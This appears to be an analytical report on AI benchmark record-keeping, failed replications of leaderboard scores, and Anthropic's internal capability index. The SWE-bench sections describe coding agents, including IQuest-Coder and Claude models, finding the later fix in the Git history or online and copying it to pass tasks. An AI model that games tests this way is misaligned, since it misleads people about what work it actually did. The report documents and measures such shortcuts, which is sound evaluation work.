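The corpus contains AI evaluations that contributors submitted or programs could collect, so it isn't a random sample, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models. Results with several sources are even less typical, since organisations tend to test the same popular models on the same popular benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro alone, 166 models have results from at least two organisations, and only six of them exceed the threshold. The rate of disagreement probably varies widely between benchmarks, so an analyst can't apply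 the overall rate to a particular leaderboard.

### Who has to follow which standard

Only contributors to the Every Eval Ever database have to use its format. The database's software rejects records that lack a required field, but few fields are required, and "unknown" can be an acceptable entry. For example, the HELM record for GPT-4o lists both the harness version and the provider as unknown. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements loose because a stricter format would have excluded many existing results. A valid record can therefore be of little use for a merge. When each of the database's 31 reporting formats gets equal weight, only 23% of results include a temperature and 30% include a number of samples.

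Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, launched a lighter system called Community Evals in February 2026. It displays scores on a model's page and collects them into a leaderboard for each registered benchmark. Each score must include the dataset, task and value, while the date, notes and source are optional, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The source can link to a full Every Eval Ever record, and a converter creates that link automatically for four benchmarks.

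Anyone can propose a score for any model on the site. A badge shows whether the model's author or someone else in the community submitted the score, or whether it has been independently verified. The guide doesn't explain what independent verification involves. EvalEval's own site also has a verified checkmark, which means the results came through the evaluator's official Hugging Face account. The checkmark guards against impostors, but a developer's inflated score could still carry it.

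Model authors can also reject proposed scores or hide results on their own models' pages, so they could keep good outside results and hide bad ones. An analyst who collects scores from these pages should also check the Every Eval Ever database, where model authors cannot reject or hide scores. The converter looks for existing scores before it proposes a new one, and it reports any conflict for the contributor to review. It leaves out models that have no Hugging Face page, which will include many proprietary ones.

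Official guidance recommends recording more detail but isn't binding. The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises third-party evaluators in business and government to record the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring set-up and exact code version. It also advises them to keep full logs, including those of any model that grades the answers. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves the special problems of agent evaluations to other guides.

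Two of its recommendations would help expose selection. Evaluators should record the settings they tried and discarded, and they should label each run as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. With those records, an outside analyst could see whether the published score came from the only final run or the best of several. But the document concentrates on what evaluators should keep, and the records help an analyst only if evaluators also publish them.

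As a rule of thumb, the document also suggests tuning prompts and settings on 70–80% of a benchmark's questions and reporting results only on the rest. This prevents an evaluator from fitting the prompts to the questions that are scored, but it could make the results harder to merge with leaderboard scores. On GPQA Diamond, it would leave about 40 to 59 of the 198 questions, so the result would have a standard error of around 6 points and wouldn't come from the same test as a leaderboard score on the full set. An evaluator who splits a benchmark this way should record which questions the reported score covers.

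The network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released this as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network's document still linked to that draft in July. NIST had also hosted members of the network in December 2025 to discuss good practice in automated evaluation. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI, and following it is voluntary.

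CAISI, which wrote the draft, is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its remit is still to develop guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards. In November 2026 it requested comments on another initial draft, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" means "super intelligence".

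The closest thing to an obligation is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which, as the network's document notes, requires developers' model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. The code is voluntary, so this applies only to developers that have signed it, and it doesn't require leaderboard operators to publish anything.

### What a complete record cannot prove

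Software can check that a recorded temperature is a number, but not that the evaluator used that temperature or that the contributor accurately reported the evaluator's relationship to the developer. The format can include a checksum for the file of answers, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum shows that the file is intact, but someone could calculate a valid checksum for invented answers.

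A record also can't prove which model produced the answers when the test went through a company's servers. The evaluator knows the model name they requested and perhaps the version the server reported, but can't inspect the weights or see whether the company changed its software that day. A rerun may give different answers even with every setting fixed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs can vary at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests for processing.

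When two records disagree, they may not include enough information to explain the difference. Batzner and colleagues could see from their records that HELM's published answers for one model were empty, but they needed HELM's original files to find out why.

Good documentation does not make a test valid. A record can fully describe a contaminated benchmark, and Evaluation Cards currently covers contamination only in free-text notes about a benchmark's limitations. Reuel and colleagues plan to add a structured field for it. They also worry that developers will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, although the score measures only how complete the documentation is.

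Readers can't tell from a record of one run whether there were others. A plan published before testing would help them spot any runs the evaluator left out. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

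## Leaderboard results that did not replicate

A score fails to replicate when a second party reruns the test and gets a score that differs by more than chance can explain. Sometimes only the score changes, but the new result can also change the ranking of the models or invalidate a conclusion people drew from the original score.

Scores can change a lot while the rankings stay almost the same. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Scores rose across the board, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the rankings as similar. But a few questions can reverse the order of two models that are a point apart.

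A conclusion drawn from a leaderboard can fail even if the scores and rankings replicate. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined repairs that five AI models had written in Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified runs. Software maintainers reviewed the repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. The maintainers also reviewed the original human repairs, which help show how strict they were. They would have turned down many of the passing AI repairs. Rerunning the benchmark would give about the same scores, but a reader who took "solved" to mean "ready to use" would still be wrong.

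### When the tested model was not the released one

In September 2024, Matt Shumer of the start-up HyperWrite announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and called it the best open-weight model in the world. Outside testers who ran the public weights got lower scores, and Shumer blamed a faulty upload. Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive, the company that supplied the training data, later reproduced some of the announced scores but found that a bug in his evaluation code had inflated others.

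The cause is clearer for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduced, cited an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, but the version available for download was a different one.

LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promising to change its policies and saying it would add the downloadable version (Willison, 2025). That version came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

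Meta didn't deny that the versions differed. A spokesperson called the Arena entry "a chat optimized version" and said that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, The Verge Today's copy of a report by The Verge.

Longer and better-formatted answers probably explain part of the difference. Arena's "style control" setting, which adjusts ratings for length and formatting, moved the experimental version from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. That is still far above 32nd, so either the experimental version had other advantages with voters or the adjustment missed part of the effect of its style.

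The rating of 1417 may have been roughly right for the model that Arena tested, though choosing among Meta's 27 private variants may have inflated it. The mistake was to treat it as a rating of the released model. An analyst who matched records by model family would have made this mistake. A careful reader could have noticed that the two models differed, because both Meta's announcement and the name of the leaderboard entry included the word "experimental".

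Other evidence about the released Maverick was more favourable. Meta's GPQA Diamond score agreed with Epoch AI's within the margin of error, and the model ranked 15th of 101 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. One result that doesn't replicate therefore isn't a good reason to discard everything a developer has published about a model.

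### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath when it presented o3 on 20 December 2024 (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI published its results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

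Epoch AI used 290 problems, and an earlier version of the benchmark had 180. If OpenAI used the earlier version and both sets came from the same pool, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it is far too large to be due to chance.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three explanations: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more compute during the test, or a different set of problems.

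The change of problems was probably not the only cause of the drop in o3's score. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 kept all 180 except any that were among the ten Epoch AI had made public, it included at least 35 of the problems o3 had solved, and 35 out of 290 is 12%. The new problems could therefore account for most of the drop, but only if o3 failed every one of them and had also solved all ten of the public ones.

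OpenAI's o3 scored lower than the company first reported, and a likely reason is that OpenAI used more computing for its own result. OpenAI's Mark Chen said in the December presentation that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The model had also changed. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI described the released version as better optimised for speed and everyday use than the one in the demonstration.

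The ARC Prize Foundation found a similar drop on its test of abstract reasoning, where the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. A different set of FrontierMath problems can't explain this drop.

OpenAI's December announcement also included a lower FrontierMath score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that the announcements for o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two figures, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's test of o3 therefore roughly matched OpenAI's lower figure, and only the headline figure failed to replicate. A leaderboard with one cell per model can't show both, and an analyst who enters the higher figure leaves out the conditions under which it was obtained.

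Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher level of performance from the model. The conclusion that o3 could solve a quarter of the problems was therefore wrong for someone choosing a product, though it may have been right for someone asking what OpenAI could achieve at great expense.

The order of the models is also in doubt. In December, o3 seemed to lead every earlier model by more than 20 points, but Epoch AI later measured 11% for o3-mini at high effort. With an error of nearly 2 points on each score, o3 and o3-mini are about level.

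OpenAI's role in creating the benchmark caused further suspicion. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would see only the problems. Access to the solutions makes contamination possible but doesn't readily explain the gap, because training on them should have helped the released o3 as well. Comparing scores on those 50 problems with scores on the rest would be a better test for contamination.

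Later models have scored far higher than the disputed result. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI.

### IQuest-Coder and the answers in the project history

In January 2026, IQuestLab, a developer of open-weight coding models, announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for a model with 40 billion parameters. It also published the model's transcripts. Users who read them found that the model had looked up some of the answers, according to a discussion on Hacker News.

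Each SWE-bench task comes with the project's Git history, a record of changes to the code. In older versions of the test environment, this history also contained changes made after the task's starting point, including the fix itself. An agent could find the fix with a few commands and copy it.

AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that IQuestLab reran the test in the official updated environment and got 76.2%. The model solved 26 fewer of the 500 problems than in the original result, a drop of 0.31 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.1 per index point, that is about 3 points on a capability index, or nearly three months of progress at the recent rate.

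The drop changed the order of the models. The original score would have beaten every model in the comparison that IQuestLab later published in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026):

| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder, first claim | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |
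| IQuest-Coder, corrected | 76.2% |

The corrected model was still ahead of the other open-weight models in the report, the best of which scored 74.6%. But the new ranking is also uncertain, because the table probably mixes scores from different set-ups. GPT-5.1's 76.3% matches OpenAI's own figure, which is well above the score reported with Epoch AI's scaffold, while IQuestLab used an evaluation framework based on another system, R2E-Gym.

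The corrected figure also comes from the developer, so it isn't an independent replication. Outsiders can at least check it, because IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* provides the evaluation code and the complete transcripts. Published transcripts exposed the original mistake within days. If IQuestLab had published only the total score, the 81.4% might not have been corrected.

In another Hacker News discussion, members of the SWE-bench team described the flaw as an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide later changes, but it didn't hide everything. One of them said the problem seemed to affect only more recent models, perhaps because their training had rewarded shortcuts.

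### The same flaw in other models' results

The problem also affected a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that its task-preparation software removed later changes from Python projects but left them in projects in other languages. The paper tested eight models on the 300 tasks before and after removing those changes, using the same scaffold each time.

None of the eight models scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 by 5 (15 tasks) and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2 (6 tasks). A loss of six tasks could be chance, but if each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would fall only about once in 256 times. Allowing for ties makes it somewhat more likely that no model would rise, but this would still be rare.

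*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of a model using the history. On a task from Django, a Python web framework, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later fix, noted that it was missing from the current code and implemented the same change, including the explanatory comment. In a total score, this would count as one more solved task.

Even without the Git history, an agent may still find the repair online. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reviewed transcripts from Opus 4.8 Max. In 57% of them, the model had found the repair on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had taken the repair from the Git history. Epoch AI now guards against both by removing the later history and blocking network access during its SWE-bench Verified runs.

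### When only the grading changed

A second party can also overturn a result without running the model again. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench problems, applied them to existing repairs, and found that 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. It also improved the software that reads the test results and found labelling errors in 271 problems.

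At the time, Amazon-Q-Developer-Agent was first on the leaderboard and devlo was second. After the corrections, they were tied for first. Rerunning both agents with the original tests would probably not have exposed the error, because those tests would have accepted the same incomplete repairs.

Epoch AI made a similar correction to its own results in January 2026. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes mistakes in two of the benchmark's hardest problems. One had a grading error, so Epoch AI regraded its saved answers, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained a point. The other had an error in its wording, so Epoch AI reran it with every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

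Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each is worth 2.1 percentage points, and the two corrections together raised those two models' scores by about 4 points. An analyst who had copied their scores a week earlier would still have the old figures under the same benchmark name.

### Rerunning HELM question by question

Batzner and colleagues reran a fixed set of results from HELM, the Stanford harness, whereas famous cases usually begin with a surprising score. They tested three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks in which each question takes a single reply, and compared the published and new scores for every question.

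The researchers made 42 comparisons, each between a model's published and new results on a single benchmark. They could match the questions in 39 of them. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, where the two runs had used different examples.

The largest disagreement among the 39 matched comparisons was for Pythia, on the reasoning test where HELM had trimmed every published reply to nothing. Randomness in the model can't explain the disagreement because both runs used a temperature of zero. The published run went through the company Together AI, while Batzner and colleagues ran the model on their own machines.

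On WikiFact, which asks models to complete factual statements, the two runs gave the same score for 92.2% of the items with Pythia, 92.0% with Vicuna and 92.7% with Falcon. WikiFact uses a temperature of 1, so some answers should change between runs, and the roughly 8% of items with different scores can't be treated as a failure rate.

If a model has a probability p of getting a question right each time, two independent runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

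$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Questions differ in difficulty, so Batzner and colleagues average this over all of them:

$$\text{average agreement} = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here p̄ is the average chance of success, and Var(p) measures how much that chance varies between questions. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly on average. If every question has the same 10% chance, two runs will agree on 82% of them. If the model always gets the same tenth of the questions right and the rest wrong, the runs will agree on every question. Agreement of 92% is between these extremes, so ordinary randomness could produce it.

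The two runs weren't quite equivalent, however. The instructions asked for five answers per question, and the new run saved all five, but HELM's published file contains only one. The extra chances to be right could account for some of the mismatches.

Agreement on individual questions also differs from agreement on the total score. Two runs that agree on 92% of right-or-wrong items could have the same total if the changes cancel out, or totals 8 percentage points apart if every change goes the same way. An analyst who only wants to merge average scores needs to compare the totals.

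Several other comparisons had smaller differences, mostly for Pythia. In spot checks, most answers matched, but some had really changed. Batzner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the copy of the model, its numerical precision or the software that ran it. Epoch AI lists similar causes for gaps between model providers and notes that even the way a provider splits a model across processors has a small, measurable effect.

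### Which failures a record would reveal

The cases have different causes, and a provenance record or a rerun would help with only some of them:

| Case | Main cause | Would a provenance record reveal it? | Would a rerun reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | A customised version took the test | Yes, with the exact model version | Yes, using the released version |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Probably more computing, among other differences | Yes, with the full settings | Yes, but not the reason |
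| Reflection 70B | A scoring bug and a disputed upload | Only with the evaluation code and weights | Yes |
| IQuest-Coder | Repairs left in the project history | Yes, with transcripts | Only in a corrected environment |
| HELM, Entity-Matching | Different examples | Yes, with the text of the questions | Yes, if the tester compares the questions |
| HELM, empty answers | Replies cut off at the first line break | Yes, with the answers | Yes, if the new run avoids the fault |
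| SWE-bench's inadequate tests | Incomplete repairs could pass | No | No |
| Repairs that maintainers rejected | Passing the tests isn't enough for acceptance | No | No |

A short record naming the exact model version would have been enough for Maverick, because the version was the whole problem. IQuest-Coder needed a much fuller record, including transcripts. Listing the test environment's version would have helped only readers who already knew that version had a flaw. The transcripts showed the model looking up answers, so users could find the flaw without knowing about it in advance.

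Rerunning a test in exactly the same way can reproduce a mistake. Someone who tested IQuest-Coder in the old environment would probably have got a score close to 81.4% and might have reported a successful replication. Changing the environment lowered the score. An evaluator checking a surprising result should therefore rerun the test twice, once with the original settings to see whether the developer reported the result accurately, and once in the evaluator's own set-up to see whether the result depends on the original settings.

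Some differences appear only in a rerun. HELM's published results for Pythia could not have shown that a few answers would change on another machine. Transcripts can show that a model copied repairs, but not how many of those tasks it would have solved without copying. Measuring that required rerunning the eight models in *Claw-SWE-Bench*.

Records and reruns don't help when the benchmark accepts bad work or its answer key contains errors. *UTBoost* found such faults with extra tests, METR used maintainers' judgement, and an audit of FrontierMath's questions found others.

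### Results that did replicate, and the missing failure rate

Many results hold up when someone checks them. Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond did not differ significantly from developers' published figures for any of eight models. OpenAI's lower figure for o3 on FrontierMath roughly matched Epoch AI's result. Before running DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through another provider, Fireworks, Epoch AI found that the model did as well on public benchmarks through Fireworks as through DeepSeek's own service.

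Successful replications get less attention than failed ones. A news site has little reason to report that a second laboratory got the same score, and the laboratory may not publish the result. People also choose which evaluations to rerun partly based on how surprising the scores look.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 published scores are seriously wrong. Testers rerun the 20 most suspicious and find that 10 are wrong. Half of the reruns fail, although the true failure rate is 5%. Dividing the well-known failures by all published scores would instead underestimate the rate, putting it close to zero, because every score that nobody has rerun would count as a success.

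The results in the HELM rerun weren't chosen for their notoriety, but they don't give a general failure rate either. If the three comparisons with different examples and the one with empty answers count as failures, the rate is 4 out of 42, or about 10%. By benchmark, it is 2 out of 14, or 14%. The three Entity-Matching failures share a cause, so they aren't independent evidence. All the models were also old and small, and none of the tests involved agents using tools, where differences in set-up matter most.

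Reuel and colleagues found disagreements between reporting organisations, but these don't fill the gap, because the sample favours popular models and benchmarks and the threshold for disagreement doesn't account for chance.

A better estimate would start with a random sample of published scores, chosen before anyone knew which looked suspicious. If 5 out of 100 reruns failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. Researchers would have to decide in advance whether a failure meant a different score, a different order or a different conclusion, and publish every rerun. They would also need the original settings, which most published records leave out. Excluding scores that lack settings would make the sample unrepresentative again, since evaluators who document their tests well may also make fewer mistakes.

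## Indexes that combine outside and in-house results

The clearest example of an index that combines in-house and outside results is the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it maintains. Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic uses the AECI to see whether its models are improving faster than they used to. This matters for safety because one threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy is AI speeding up research enough to compress two years of progress into one.

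### How the AECI joins the two sets

Anthropic combines internal and external scores in one dataset and fits Epoch AI's equation to all of them, which puts the models and benchmarks on a single scale. The dataset covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A model that ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning counts as two.

Most of the models in the table come from outside Anthropic, but outsiders can't run most of the benchmarks. The outside and in-house results connect only through Claude models with scores on public benchmarks and any rival models that Anthropic has tested on internal ones. An internal benchmark run only on Claude models helps rank them against each other but not against GPT or Gemini.

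Anthropic acknowledges that the link relies on few shared evaluations and models, and warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. It also has few benchmarks hard enough for its best model, Mythos Preview. This makes the model's score less certain, because very high benchmark scores measure capability less precisely than middling ones.

### The error bars

To calculate error bars, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bars for Mythos Preview are large, but they may still be too narrow. Suppose a model's capability were a simple average of n benchmark readings with a standard deviation of s. Its standard error would be s/√n. If each refit draws 80% of the benchmarks without repeats, the refits scatter with a standard deviation of

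$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{0.8n}\,(1-0.8)} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is half the standard error, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. The AECI isn't a simple average, so the factor won't be exactly one half, but its error bars probably understate how much the scores would change with a fresh set of benchmarks. The error bars also don't reflect any offset that affects all the outside scores, since every refit would include it.

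### Measuring acceleration

Anthropic plots AECI scores against time for the models that set a new high for the company, each in its highest-scoring configuration. It then fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before.

Placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn gives a growth rate 1.86 to 4.3 times as high after the break as before it. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

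The higher ratio is fragile because only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, define the later line, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after it released Opus 4.6. A 2-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change that line's slope by about 12 points a year and the ratio by about 0.8.

The sparse link between inside and outside scores matters less here than it might seem. Suppose it shifts every score by b and stretches the scale by a factor a, so that a model of capability C gets aC + b. Then

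$$\frac{a\times\text{later slope}}{a\times\text{earlier slope}} = \frac{\text{later slope}}{\text{earlier slope}}$$

and the ratio is unchanged. An analyst can therefore trust the AECI more for Claude's own trend than for Claude's lead over a rival. Uneven distortion is a different matter. If some benchmarks inflate only the newest models' scores, they raise the later slope and leave the earlier one alone.

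Anthropic ran two kinds of robustness check. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Its greatest remaining uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic kept to the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which it notes is also a selection.

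The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so couldn't affect the slope ratio. Anthropic instead measured how far each model stood above the trend up to Opus 4.6, and got about 1.0 point for Opus 4.7 and 5.8 for Mythos Preview. The slope of that trend was 13.6 points a year, down from 15.7 in the earlier card. A refit could explain the change, but anyone who combined the old slope with a new score would be mixing two versions of the scale.

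### METR's analysis

To examine the question, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

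Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is wider than the confidence interval, so the choice of analysis adds at least as much uncertainty as the noise in the scores. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

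One of those choices is which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model. He thinks that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then continued at the old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph with such a jump and still found a steeper slope afterwards, with a ratio of 1.63.

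When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the other companies' scores overstate their models' abilities and 1.4 may be too low.

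nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests an explanation in which both estimates could be right. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry as a whole had therefore already sped up before Anthropic did. On this account, Anthropic may have been catching up with a method that OpenAI adopted earlier.

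The 1.4 estimate also depends more on the link between the two sets of scores. For example, if a rival leads in October 2025 with 152 points and a Claude model leads a year later with 176, the frontier has risen by 24 points. If it previously rose by 14 points a year, the ratio is 1.7. But if the link overstates all the rivals' scores by 3 points, the true rise is 27 points and the ratio is 1.9. An error of that size would explain only part of METR's gap.

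Outsiders can't settle the matter by refitting the index, because they don't have the internal scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### The index beside pretraining loss

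A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared the AECI with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories pace their work using limits on this loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code.

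The AECI does reflect those gains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists scores of 130, 133 and 140 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but its AECI was 137 and o3's was 149.

These figures also allow a rough check of the AECI against the public index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130:

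| Model | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |

The AECI's scale is close to Epoch AI's, but not close enough to mix scores from the two. o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1 on the AECI and 4.4 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. The agreement between the scales is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements, because Anthropic takes much of its data on other companies' models from Epoch AI.

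Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outside laboratories can't rerun the tests because they don't have access to the unreleased models, so these points depend entirely on Anthropic's own measurements.

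### Whether Anthropic tunes its models to its own tests

A developer sees its internal benchmarks every day and may train its models to do well on them, even without using the test questions. It also tends to track the skills it is trying to improve. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI may rely heavily on coding tasks for agents. If so, the index could rise quickly while other abilities improve more slowly.

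A constant amount of tuning wouldn't produce acceleration, though. Adding 5 points to every Claude model's score would raise the whole trend without changing its slope. Tuning could have raised the slope ratio only if it increased, or became more effective, around the time of the break. That is plausible, because a developer whose models are easier to train on a new kind of task will get more out of the same effort. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR accepts that overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated its estimate.

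Some evidence suggests that tuning isn't the whole explanation. nostalgebraist also finds Anthropic's break in the ordinary ECI, which doesn't use the internal benchmarks, though that break could still reflect tuning to public benchmarks. METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals also counts against the tuning explanation, but METR offers it as only one possible reading.

Anthropic could test the objection by fitting its models' trend twice, once with internal benchmarks and once with public ones. A much higher slope ratio on the internal set would suggest tuning, or at least faster progress on the skills Anthropic cares about. If the ratios matched, the internal results would give little further reason to suspect tuning. Anthropic could publish both ratios without revealing any test questions.

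### Four policies for outside scores

An organisation with both outside and in-house results can pool them all, use only those from its own reruns, correct each source's scores before pooling them, or keep the two sets separate and compare them.

Pooling all results works best when there are many sources and their offsets go in different directions. Suppose estimates of a model's capability from outside benchmarks are each off by around 5 index points, some too high and some too low. Averaging 25 benchmarks reduces the error to about 1 point, or less than a month of progress at the recent rate. Pooling also gives the widest coverage, so an index of the whole industry almost has to use it.

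Using only rerun scores works well for choosing between a few available models. The evaluator controls the scaffold, the limits and the model version, and can read every transcript. But the evaluator also has to keep its own method fixed, which takes discipline. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 4 on all 500 problems without reasoning, then turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs for Opus 4.6, then went back to five runs for Mythos Preview. Putting these scores in one column would mix different methods, even though Anthropic measured them all in-house.

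The choice between pooling and rerunning comes down to a trade-off between noise and bias. Suppose a model has scores on n₁ in-house and n₂ outside benchmarks. Each gives a reading of its capability with a random error of s, and all the outside readings are too high by d. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{in-house only: } \frac{s^2}{n_1} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \frac{s^2}{n_1+n_2} + \left(\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 d^2$$

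If an index has 5 in-house benchmarks and 20 outside ones, each with a random error of 4 points, and the outside results all share an offset of d points, the mean squared error is 3.2 using the in-house scores alone and 0.64 + 0.64d² using all 25. Pooling therefore reduces the error only if d is below 2 points, which at a logistic slope of 0.1 per point is the difference between scoring 50% and 55%. Changing the scaffold alone can cause a larger offset, as it did on SWE-bench Verified.

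Correcting each source is the best policy when its offset is steady and several models have results on the same test from both places. A correction improves results on average if its standard error is smaller than the offset it removes. Correcting a source that scores models 3 points too high is clearly worthwhile if that offset is known to within 1 point, but correcting a 1-point offset with an uncertainty of 3 points will usually do more harm than good.

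An outside auditor could make such corrections much more reliable. Under one proposal, a developer would submit its model at least a week before release. The auditor would test it with the developer's tools and with a standard set-up, and publish both scores at launch. The standard score would allow fair comparisons across developers, and the other score would show what the model can do with suitable tools. Readers would also know from the auditor's tests how much the scaffold contributed.

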